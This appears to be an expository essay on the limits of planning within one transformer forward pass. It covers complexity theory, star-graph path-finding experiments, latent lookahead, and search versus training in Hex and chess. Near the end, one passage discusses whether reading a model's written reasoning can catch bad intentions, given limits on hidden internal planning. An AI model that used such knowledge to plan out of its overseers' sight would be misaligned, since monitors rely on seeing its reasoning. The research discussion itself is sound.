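| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

The last round joins the path from 0 to 8 with the path from 8 to 16. The program found both halves in round 3, before any step-by-step search from node 0 would have reached node 8. But it does far more work in total than a step-by-step search. With 17 nodes, there are 289 pairs and 17 possible midpoints for each, so the program makes 4,913 checks every round.

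The earlier example of a 1,500-step path assumed that its operations had to happen in sequence. Reachability doesn't require this, since 11 rounds of doubling cover 2,048 steps.

So far, the program computes only whether it can get somewhere. To search, it can store distances instead:

D_2k(i, j) = min over m of [D_k(i, m) + D_k(m, j)]

Suppose two edges leave the current node, and the goal is 9 steps away by one and 15 by the other. After four rounds both distances are in the table, and a final comparison picks the shorter route. This counts as internal search because the program compares the two routes by their distances at run time, even though it never visits the nodes one by one as a textbook search would.

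Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), shows that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n can recognize every regular language and decide graph connectivity. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do either at every length. The five cups show why logarithmic depth is enough for regular languages. Combining neighbouring instructions in pairs turns 16 rearrangements into 8, then 4, 2 and 1, so the number of rounds grows as log n. Since every round performs the same operation, a looped transformer could reuse one block of layers for all of them.

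Doubling also makes extra layers more valuable. Going from 15 layers to 60 raises the longest path a program can cover from 15 steps to 60 if it takes one step per layer, and from 32,768 steps to 2⁶⁰ if it completes one doubling per layer. The network would run out of room to represent the nodes long before paths reached that length.

### How much width a graph search needs

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, calculated how much room a depth-first search takes. The program moves from the current node to a neighbour it hasn't visited. If there is none, it goes back to the node it came from. The search ends when it reaches the target or has tried everything. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, with separate tokens for the start and end of each edge, then gives the target and the starting node. The transformer writes one node per move.

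Size here means the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision, which is the amount of information one attention layer can deliver to a single token. It does not count weights or running time.

On dense graphs with N nodes, a one-layer transformer needs size of order N² just to choose the next node. The token for the end of an edge contains no information about where the edge starts, so a single layer has to carry a summary of the whole edge list to the last token and find the right edge there. The proof turns this into a communication problem in which one person holds M bits, where M is the number of edges, and another must recover any one of them from a single message. The message needs order M bits, and a dense graph has order N² edges. In a sparse graph, with a few edges per node, the bound is only of order N, so it doesn't show that a second layer helps.

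Two layers need only order N log N. With 1,000 nodes, this is roughly 10,000 instead of a million, ignoring constants. The first layer copies the start of each edge onto the token for its end. The second layer has two heads. One gives a high score to the nodes that can be reached by an edge from the current node, but cancels the score of any node already in the written text. The other gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The highest score therefore goes to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise to the node the search came from.

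Most of this search takes place in the written steps. Each forward pass of the two-layer network chooses one move, using a rule for continuing a search that is stored in its weights. The text is the network's only record of the visited nodes and the route back, so exploring and backtracking require repeated passes that add to the text.

Adding layers moves some of the search into the forward pass. For any k of at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a k-layer transformer that looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps before each move. It looks ahead 2 steps with three layers, 5 with five layers, and 17 with seven layers. In the seven-layer network, the first two layers record the edges and collect the immediate neighbours. The next four layers each double the range, taking it from 1 step to 16, as on the 16-step path. The last layer chooses the move to a neighbour, which accounts for the seventeenth step.

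The network goes to the first neighbour, in a fixed order, from which the target is at most 16 steps away. If there is none, it continues the ordinary depth-first search. It therefore tests several options within one pass, but the test is crude because it doesn't distinguish a neighbour 16 steps from the target from one 2 steps away, so the route need not be the shortest. Ma and Sojoudi point out that longer look-ahead does not by itself guarantee an exponentially faster search in the worst case. The construction lets tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which ordinary language models don't allow. The size is still of order N log N, but the constant may depend on k.

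### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

Doubling works because one can join two halves of a path without knowing anything else about them. This breaks down when the outcome of an action is uncertain. A Markov decision process is a planning problem with a list of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action. The standard solution works backwards from the end:

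V_t(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V_{t+1}(s′)]

Here V_t(s) is the best expected reward from state s at time t, r is the immediate reward, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after action a. Each round computes averages and then a maximum, and the next round depends on the results.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this kind of planning is P-complete. A small construction shows why. Any circuit of AND and OR gates can be turned into a planning problem in which each gate is a state. At an OR gate, the agent chooses which of the two inputs to move to, and at an AND gate, a coin flip decides. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it ends at a true input and 0 otherwise.

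The value of an OR state is the larger of its inputs' values, so it is 1 if either input has value 1. The value of an AND state is the average of its inputs' values, so it is 1 only if both inputs have value 1. For example, in (x OR y) AND z, with x false and y and z true, the OR state has value 1 because the agent can choose y, and the AND state has value 1 because it averages 1 and 1. If z is false, the AND state's value drops to 0.5. Computing the best expected reward is therefore enough to evaluate the circuit, and evaluating circuits of this kind is already as hard as any problem in P.

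Unless NC equals P, shallow circuits of polynomial size can't solve every Markov decision process, because if they could, they could solve everything in P. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass. Letting the number of layers grow logarithmically with input size doesn't remove this limit, because log n layers of constant depth still make a circuit in NC. A transformer that writes polynomially many steps can solve these problems, since they are in P.

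Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that the deterministic versions, in which every action has a certain outcome, have fast parallel algorithms. The alternation between choice and chance, rather than planning itself, therefore makes the problem hard to parallelize. Solving a two-player game given as a full list of its positions is just as hard to parallelize, because when an adversary instead of chance picks the input at each AND gate, the agent can guarantee a reward only if both inputs are good.

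### Are the separations proved?

Each of these impossibility results is conditional on a conjecture that two complexity classes differ. The reachability result depends on TC⁰ ≠ NL, the five-cups result on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, and the result for planning under uncertainty on NC ≠ P. All three conjectures were still unproven in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled many other questions in complexity theory that autumn.

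*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science, includes a proof that L = RL = BPL. This equality means that random choices add no power to a computer with logarithmic memory. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a separation between VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n×n matrix, which is a polynomial, needs circuits larger than any fixed power of n.

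The proof doesn't carry over to Boolean circuits. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that the result gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Lower bounds for general Boolean circuits are still very weak. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports the first lower bound above linear size for checking whether all the items in a list are different. It exceeds n only by a factor of a power of log n, whereas separating NC from P requires ruling out low-depth circuits of every polynomial size.

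Proving that P differs from NP would not help either, because it would leave open whether NC equals P, which concerns only problems in P. P versus NP was itself still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there were no good approaches to it. A proof that they differ would have to show that every efficient algorithm, including every possible set of neural network weights, fails on some problem in NP.

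Conjectures can also be false. Researchers had relied for years on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n variables, takes time 2^(cn) for some c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and that the separation of VP from VNP had raised it to 96. The refutation does not disprove the conjectures about depth, which are good reasons to expect a limit but do not prove one.

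### The lookup-table loophole

A limit on depth rules out nothing unless there is also a limit on size, because a large enough circuit can store every answer. If gates can take any number of inputs, three layers are enough to compute any yes-or-no function of n bits: NOT gates, an AND gate for each n-bit input whose answer is yes, and one OR gate to combine them. With two-input gates, a depth of order n is enough. In either case, the size can reach the order of 2^n or more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by defining a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit whose size is polynomial in the number of weights.

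For small problems, a lookup table is a practical alternative to search. Four nodes allow 12 possible directed edges between different nodes, so there are 4,096 possible graphs. Each graph has 12 choices of start and target, which makes 49,152 reachability questions, and a modest network could store every answer. With 16 nodes there are 240 possible edges and about 10⁷² graphs, so no physical machine could store all the answers.

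The loophole also affects chess. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so the theorems about growing inputs don't strictly apply to it. A shallow circuit for perfect play exists, but it is far too large for any real network. For a problem of fixed size, depth and memory have to be considered together, and these theorems don't provide the constants needed to do that.

### Representable, best and learned

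Even with a limit on size, the theorems concern which functions a circuit can compute, not how it computes them. If no shallow circuit solves every Markov decision process, then no program on a shallow machine does, whether it searches or uses stored rules. The theorems therefore can't show which kind of program comes closer to doing so.

Bounded optimality compares average scores in a given environment, while the theorems require a correct answer to every input. Suppose the exit is at most 17 steps away in 90 percent of mazes. Seven layers of look-ahead would find a route in those mazes, although the same machine can't decide reachability at every distance. This look-ahead search may be the best program the machine can run, or heuristics that also solve some of the longer mazes may score higher. Which is better depends on how regular the mazes are.

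Whether training finds the best program is a separate question. Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can train their two-layer transformer to carry out depth-first search. The network learns from examples of one graph shape, yet its loss approaches zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. In a simulation with 16 nodes, it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 search states tested, which came from 300 random graphs.

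The theorem's assumptions make training much easier. The first layer is fixed in advance, as is the part of the second layer that determines what information its two heads pass on, so training adjusts only how those heads match tokens to one another. The training data contain every relabelling of the nodes equally often, and each example includes a correct written search for the network to imitate. The weights must also start at small values in a particular pattern. If they all start equal, then under one convention for the activation function's slope at zero, the head responsible for backtracking never becomes active. The machine, the data and the best program are the same in both cases, but training reaches that program in only one of them.

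Sometimes the theory predicts what networks learn. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* found that the depth needed to train transformers on regular languages closely matched the depth the theory requires. But tracking an automaton has an exact answer at every step, and no heuristic does comparably well. Path-finding is a harder test of what training selects, especially when the network is shown only the correct next move and must learn whether to merge paths or rely on shortcuts.

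## Training experiments on planning in one pass

A training experiment can hold the machine fixed and vary how much planning the task needs. Most such experiments use path-finding in graphs, because the experimenter can set the path length exactly. In early experiments, one group found that transformers could not learn to look four steps ahead within a forward pass, while another trained a six-layer transformer to look 20 steps ahead. The results differed mostly because the groups used different training data.

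### The star-graph task

A star graph has a start node in the middle and several branches of equal length. Here is one with three branches of three nodes each:

- 7 → 4 → 12 → 9
- 7 → 15 → 2 → 6
- 7 → 11 → 8 → 3

The network never sees the branches laid out like this. Its input is a shuffled list of the nine edges, followed by the start and the target:

2–6, 7–11, 4–12, 8–3, 15–2, 12–9, 7–4, 11–8, 7–15. Start 7, target 6.

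The network has to output the first node on the way from 7 to 6, which is 15. One way to find it is to work backwards from the target 6, which shares an edge with 2, which shares an edge with 15, which shares an edge with 7. This takes three steps, and a branch of m nodes takes m steps.

Nothing near the start reveals the answer. Nodes 4, 15 and 11 each appear in two edges, one of which connects to node 7, and each begins a branch of the same length. The labels are random in every graph, so they give no clue either. A network that can't trace the path can only guess, and it will be right a third of the time.

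Shuffling the edges removes one more cue, their order in the text. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, kept each branch's edges together and in order, and put the question before the graph. All 11 training runs succeeded at every number of branches from two to five, since a network can find the target and jump back a fixed distance in the text. When the edges were shuffled, every run failed.

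Memorizing the answers is also infeasible. Even a graph with two branches of six nodes has 13! (about 6.2 billion) ways to assign its 13 labels, and each is a different question.

Working backwards from the target follows a single path, so it counts as look-ahead rather than search. A network could also follow all three branches outwards at once and pick the one that reaches 6. That would be a simple search, because it compares options by whether they reach the target. We can't tell from a correct answer which method the network used.

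### The first failures

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the task and asked for the whole path instead of just its first node. They trained a small transformer from scratch, a larger one pretrained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a recurrent network. Each model perfectly fitted its training set of up to 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right branch no more often than chance.

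Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the way language models learn. Training normally supplies the correct earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one. Given 15, the model can find 2 without planning, by looking for the edge that begins with 15. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's movements. To check for it, they supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first node. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

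The network can use the cheat to predict every node except the first, so only the first node provides a training signal for tracing a path, and that signal is very weak. Suppose a network has to combine four look-ups and there are ten candidate rules for each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations is right, and a network with three correct rules out of four still ends up at an arbitrary node. The score doesn't improve until all four rules are correct, so gradient descent gets no signal from partial progress.

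The same networks learned the task easily when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path in reverse, because each node can then be found from the previous one with a single look-up. Hiding the earlier nodes of the path during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs, where the network learned the nodes closest to the target first. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports reliable success with a different training objective that hides varying parts of the sequence and has the network fill them in from the tokens on both sides.

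Frydenlund trained networks to produce only the first node, which removes the opportunity to cheat, and they still failed. The cheat seems to do harm by using up the training signal from the intermediate nodes, rather than by getting in the way of planning itself. Frydenlund also proved that an ordinary language-model transformer can represent a solution, by writing one in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. Weights that solve the task therefore exist, but training had not produced them.

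### Training on shallow and deep graphs together

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers to predict the next node on a path to a goal in directed graphs without cycles. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps a program must follow before it can tell the right choice from the wrong ones. If the goal is ten steps away but every other branch stops after two, the program needs a look-ahead of only two to rule out the other branches.

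They trained the same six-layer design on three distributions of graphs:

- The naïve distribution connects nodes at random. Most of its problems need a look-ahead of only one or two, and anything above six is astronomically rare.
- The star distribution contains star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches.
- The balanced distribution gives every look-ahead up to 20 an equal share. Its wrong branches are at least as long as the right one. It also adds a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with random connections, so that the network can't pick out the start or the right branch by counting edges.

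Each network was trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The network trained on the naïve distribution did badly at a look-ahead of five, even though its training data included some such problems. The star-trained network did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naïve ones. Only the network trained on the balanced distribution was nearly perfect on all three distributions.

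To find out how the successful networks worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and checked whether the answer or later attention changed. They then altered single node labels and positions in the input to see what information each important weight depended on. On almost all of the problems they examined, each layer merged shorter stretches of path into longer ones, for all nodes in parallel, much as in the doubling procedure for shallow circuits. The same analysis found no such pattern in an untrained network.

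The learned version is less exact than true doubling, as the networks often joined shorter stretches than they could have. A network trained on look-aheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer, whereas four exact doublings would have covered 16. But path merging comes close to internal search, since the network computes at run time which neighbours lead to the goal and uses the result to select its next step.

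With eight layers and 14 random starting points for each graph size, the share of runs that learned the training distribution fell as the graphs grew, and was close to zero for the largest. Making the network bigger didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached a mediocre plateau sooner, but network size had no clear relation to how long they took to leave it. The pattern was similar in networks with the one-way attention of ordinary language models, where each token can use only earlier ones.

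Letting the networks write out a depth-first search one move at a time didn't help much either. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, so larger graphs no longer required deeper networks. But larger graphs still took more training, and bigger networks needed fewer examples but no less computation overall.

### One depth at a time

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, went back to star graphs and removed the easy cases. They trained each network on graphs of a single depth, with the first node of the path as the only answer. A network trained at five steps never saw a problem of three. They tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and to compare these fairly they converted accuracy into a skill score:

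skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of branches. Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect play gives 1. An accuracy of 70 percent corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model passes at a given depth if its skill is significantly above zero for at least one number of branches, meaning that guessing would do that well less than once in 100,000 tries.

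The smallest model was a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch. The others were language models that already had general training. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned most of these, meaning they trained them further on the new task. They couldn't fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so they gave it three solved examples in the prompt and switched off its written reasoning.

| Model | Training graphs for each setting | Greatest depth passed |
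|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's success at three steps is consistent with the earlier failures, because the smallest graphs Bachmann and Nagarajan reported on had branches of four nodes, one step past the point where this network stops learning.

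The small transformer's accuracy fell abruptly, from perfect at three steps with up to five branches to chance at four steps with any number of branches. In training, it first learned to name some neighbour of the start, which brought it up to chance. Then it either jumped almost at once to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorize the training graphs. In the successful runs with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path between target and start, with attention in earlier layers focused on the target and in later layers further back towards the start. This looks like backward tracing, although attention patterns alone don't prove it.

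Xu and colleagues also tried 16 and 32 layers instead of eight, more attention heads, and wider layers, but every version failed on four-step paths. Some larger versions did worse on three-step paths. Eight layers should be enough for a four-step path, even at one step per layer, so having too few layers was never a likely explanation.

GPT-5.4 reached five steps without examples in the prompt and seven with them. Its average skill with examples was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, and at eight it was indistinguishable from guessing. Fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting for every other language model, so seven is best treated as a minimum for what GPT-5.4 could learn. The models are also harder to compare than the table suggests, because cost limited GPT-4o to 100 training graphs per setting, while the small transformer had a thousand times as many. Xu and colleagues doubt that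 more data would help much, since failure is so sudden and extra data didn't help the open models, but they can't rule it out for GPT-4o.

Once a model had learned to trace a path, it could often trace longer paths than those it was trained on. Models trained on five-step paths still beat chance at up to eight steps, though they did worse as the path grew. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never beat chance. Beyond the training depth, 95 percent of Qwen 2.5-7B's mistakes were later nodes on the correct branch instead of the first one. The model had worked back from the target and stopped too early.

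Xu and colleagues' models did much better when trained to write out each node on the way back from the target. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect at 20 steps, the longest path tested. The small transformer also managed 20 steps, except with ten branches. Tracing the path back is much easier than the written depth-first search that Saparov and colleagues' networks struggled with, because there is only one way back from the target and the model doesn't have to keep track of dead ends.

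Not all of this can be credited to the ability to write, because the models also now saw the correct answer to every intermediate step during training. A further experiment helps to separate the two factors. Starting from the small transformer that wrote out its path, the experimenters removed the written steps one at a time until only the answer remained. On graphs with two branches, the network could then trace six steps in a single pass, twice its previous limit, with the same eight layers. With three or more branches, it still failed at four steps.

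### Why easy examples help

Saparov and colleagues trained their networks on every look-ahead from one to 20 steps, while Xu and colleagues trained theirs on only one depth. A network that can trace two steps has already learned most of what it needs to trace three. Training on a range of depths rewards each extension, so the network never has to learn the whole procedure at once.

The machines also differed, since most of Saparov and colleagues' networks let every token attend to every other, while those of Xu and colleagues used one-way attention. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that one-way attention accounts for some of the difficulty. A token can pass information only to later tokens, so the network needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first in the list. The training data could make up for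 this. An eight-layer transformer with one-way attention failed on star graphs with as few as nine nodes, but learned the task when the training graphs varied in size.

Other changes to the data also worked. In one, the target could be any node on a branch instead of always the last. In another, Frydenlund trained networks on trees with side branches, and they did better on plain stars than networks trained on stars. This is hard to explain unless the trees supplied smaller versions of the same problem. But none of these methods kept working as the graphs grew.

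There is a theoretical result along the same lines. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task in which a number passes through a series of permutations, or reorderings, of the numbers from 1 to N:

f(x) = σ_k(π_k( … σ_1(π_1(x)) … ))

The prompt supplies the permutations σ, which change from problem to problem. The network has to store the permutations π, which stay the same, in its weights. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute a series of k steps exactly, so four layers are enough for eight steps.

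The same machine can be easy or practically impossible to train on this task, depending on the examples. If training uses only problems of the full length k, the number of examples or the computing time must grow exponentially with k. This holds for any method that learns from averages over examples, which is a standard way to model gradient descent. If training also includes problems of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, both grow only polynomially with N and k, whether the easy problems come first or are mixed in with the hard ones. In the four-layer network, the first layer handles single steps and each later layer doubles the length, so each new length requires only one more layer to work. The proof doesn't cover star graphs, which have no hidden permutations to learn.

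In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to answer questions that chain together two, three or four facts without writing out their reasoning. The amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of facts. Starting with easier questions slowed this growth but didn't eliminate it. The number of layers needed also grew in proportion to the length of the chain, so depth was a limit on this task.

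### The best program and the one training finds

Training may not find the best program for a machine, so a run's score sets a lower limit on the best program's score but no upper limit. A failed run therefore doesn't show that look-ahead or search is a bad program for the machine.

In the star-graph experiments, training sometimes missed better programs that the network could run. Qwen 3-32B did better on eight-step graphs with weights learned from five-step graphs than with weights learned from eight-step graphs. Both sets of weights run on the same network, so training on eight-step graphs missed a better program for that task. With the small transformer on two-branch graphs, gradually removing the written steps produced weights that solve four, five and six steps, while direct training had found no weights that solve any of these.

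Some of the failures also seem to be due to chance. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B learned the task with four or five branches but not with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned it with two, three, five and ten branches but not with four. A limit on what the machine can represent would not produce that pattern. Xu and colleagues also took a version of Qwen 3-32B that had trained successfully on one kind of five-step graph and tested it at that depth with all five numbers of branches. Its skill was nearly perfect, even on the graphs where direct training had failed.

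Proof that a better program exists for two branches doesn't show that one exists for ten, or for graphs of several hundred nodes. When Saparov and colleagues' networks failed on larger graphs, training may have failed to find the right weights, the networks may have been too small, or both. Larger networks didn't learn more reliably, which suggests that the problem was training, but Saparov and colleagues tested this at only one graph size.

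Star graphs also make it too easy for search to beat heuristics, because they are designed so that the only realistic alternative to tracing a path is guessing. If the machine can trace the path, its best program does so. We can infer very little from this about chess or ordinary language, where a good rule of thumb may score as well as look-ahead or better.

The naïve distribution is a little closer to those cases. Problems with a long look-ahead are so rare there that failing them barely lowers a network's average score. The network trained on naïve graphs may therefore score close to the best possible on them, even though it fails at a look-ahead of five. But the network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on naïve graphs too, so path merging was possible on the same machine and scored slightly higher. The naïve examples provided very little training signal for it.

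Path tracing may not be planning at all. In one experiment, Frydenlund had networks write out the first node of each branch alongside its last. They could list the first nodes correctly but couldn't match them with the last nodes, even though this involves no choice between branches. The networks seem to have trouble reassembling a branch from shuffled edges. Frydenlund therefore warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general. The warning seems right for the exact ceilings of three, five and seven steps, which could easily be different in a domain with more familiar material.

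How real systems behave depends more on the solution training produces than on the best solution. Xu and colleagues see their results as encouraging for the safety practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, because models that can't learn to plan deeply within a forward pass have to write their plans down. But ordinary training data mix easy and hard problems, and that mixture makes deep look-ahead learnable. GPT-5.4 was presumably trained on such a mixture, yet it got no further than seven steps on an unfamiliar puzzle. This is reasonable evidence of a practical limit in the models tested, but the limit depends on how developers train their models and could change without any change to the machine.

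### Changing the machine

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) changed the machine by letting a transformer run several times before it produces its next visible token, a method called latent lookahead. After each run, the network's final activations go back into its input as an extra token, without being converted into a word. Training teaches the network to predict the next token of the correct answer from the first extra token, the one after that from the second, and so on. The extra tokens can attend to each other in both directions, so a conclusion about a later part of the answer can correct an earlier part.

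Sudoku shows why this might help. Suppose a row in a four-by-four puzzle has blanks in its first and third cells and still needs a 1 and a 3. Either number could go in the first cell. But if the third cell's column already contains a 1, the third cell must be 3, so the first must be 1. A network that fills in the cells from left to right has to work out the third cell before it can determine the first.

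Noci and colleagues tested a two-layer transformer in three versions. One was an ordinary network. Another had the same number of extra tokens, but they were blank "pause" tokens that the network processed in parallel. The third used latent lookahead. The table gives the percentage of problems each one solved:

| Task | Ordinary | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
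| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| Choosing which of two nodes a graph connects to the start | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The network used 19 extra tokens for the small Sudoku and 70 for the large one, enough to cover the whole solution. Adding ordinary layers helped far less. On the small puzzles, accuracy was 78 percent with two layers, 82.4 percent with 16 and 80 percent with 32. With only 200 test puzzles, these differences could easily be chance. Latent lookahead with 15 passes through two layers solved 89 percent, using about as much computation as a 30-layer network.

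Latent lookahead is better evidence that the machine matters than the comparison with written backtracking, but it adds both extra passes and a training target for each of them. Noci and colleagues separated the two changes by running the same passes with a target only for the last one. That version did better than the ordinary network but worse than the full method, so the extra passes and the extra targets both contributed.

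It is less certain whether the network searches during those passes. When the experimenters converted the extra tokens into probabilities for the digits 1 to 4, the probabilities for some tokens were spread over several digits, and those for the first token concentrated on the correct digit over successive passes. A network that compared candidates would produce this pattern, but so would one that gradually became more confident in a single line of deduction. The method also did little for two small language models already trained on ordinary text. On mathematics and logic problems, they performed roughly as well as models given standard training, and they seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead at all.

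## Trading training for search in board games

On a star graph, a network can only trace the path or guess, but in a board game, stored rules of thumb win many games, which makes them a more viable alternative to search. An experimenter can also measure how much search adds by having the same trained network play with and without an external search program.

Most of these studies measure strength in Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A player who is 100 points ahead should score about 64 percent, and one who is 400 points ahead about 91 percent. Ratings from different pools of opponents can't be compared directly.

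### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a better-trained network can replace in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from one neuron to eight layers of 1,024, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each network learned by AlphaZero's method, from games against itself with a tree search of 64 positions per move. Jones saved copies during training, which gave 2,800 players to compare, and used a program that plays perfectly on these boards to set the top of the scale of playing strength.

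Over most of the range, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. Jones then took networks trained for the 9×9 board and varied how many positions they searched during play, from 512 down to one. With a one-position search, the program plays the network's own choice.

For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player could give up about 15-fold in run-time computation and stay equally strong. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, this means that for a fixed strength

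run-time computation ∝ (training computation)^(−1.18)

The relation held all the way down to a one-position search.

Suppose a network trained with 10^15 operations needs to search 225 positions per move to reach some strength. One of the networks that Jones found sufficient for perfect 9×9 play uses about 500,000 operations per position. If the network stays that size, the exchange rate gives:

| Training operations | Positions searched per move | Operations saved per move, compared with the row above | Moves before the extra training pays off |
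|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 225 | | |
| 10^16 | 15 | 105 million | 86 million |
| 10^17 | 1 | 7 million | 13 billion |

The second tenfold increase in training takes ten times as much extra compute as the first and saves only a fifteenth as much search compute per move, so it takes 150 times as many moves for the savings to match the extra training. A player who will make a few million moves should keep searching, while extra training may be the better choice for a network that will be used in a huge number of games.

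Jones had expected run-time search to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones eventually explained this by noting that a search only has to improve the move in one position, whereas training has to improve moves across every position that might come up. The toy model of training and run-time effort depends on the same difference, since its stored tuning has to cover every instance.

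Bounded optimality, however, doesn't count the computation used in training, so we can take the network trained with 10^17 operations as given and ask whether search would improve it further. In Jones's experiments, larger searches did improve a given network, until the gains levelled off. Search can't improve a network that already plays perfectly by itself. Such a network is a realistic prospect on a 9×9 Hex board but not in chess.

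The figure of 15 comes from one game on one board size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, which supports the finding about training but not the rate at which training can replace search.

### Chess without a tree search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues tried to store as much of a chess engine's search as possible in a network's weights. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,900 days. They trained transformers to predict these estimates, the largest of which had 16 layers and 270 million weights.

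That network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Many positions in its games were not in the training data, so it can't have relied on memorized positions alone.

The system searches one move deep, although it is often called searchless. The network predicts how good each legal move is, and the surrounding code plays the highest-rated one without looking at any replies. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to name the best move in a single pass. With the same number of training examples, these were about 250 points weaker than the networks that rated moves or positions. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data, since the name of the best move carries less information than a score.

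They also timed each player and ran a tournament, which makes it possible to compare programs at similar time budgets:

| Player | Milliseconds per move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, one pass | 4 | 2292 | 88.6 |
| AlphaZero, one pass | 5 | 1777 | 56.1 |
| 270M transformer, every legal move rated | 57 | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, 400-simulation tree search | 116 | 2858 | 99.6 |
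| Leela, every legal move rated | 117 | 2418 | 95.9 |
| AlphaZero, every legal move rated | 127 | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero, 400-simulation tree search | 293 | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1,501 | 2935 | 100.0 |

With 5 milliseconds per move, the best of these players is Leela's network run once. With 120 milliseconds, the best is the same network used in a tree search, which is 440 points stronger than simply comparing the legal moves. The comparison was slow because the code rated the moves one after another. Rating them together would save time but wouldn't make the player stronger.

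This is close to a test of bounded optimality, because the weights stay the same and only the time allowed changes. But the table includes only existing programs, and none in this tournament used the time of 400 simulations for one pass through a much larger network. The 270M transformer comes closest, but its training data and design were both different.

### Where the stored version falls short

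Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data, still finished about 410 points ahead of the 270M transformer. Chess masters who studied the transformer's games found that it lost to other programs mostly through single tactical blunders. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance, which a program that examined the opponent's replies would have found.

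The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all had a predicted chance of winning near 100 percent, it might start on one winning plan and switch to another on the next move. In one position, a smaller version of the network passed over a mate in three for a mate in five. To address this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99 percent, so some of the player's endgame moves depended on search.

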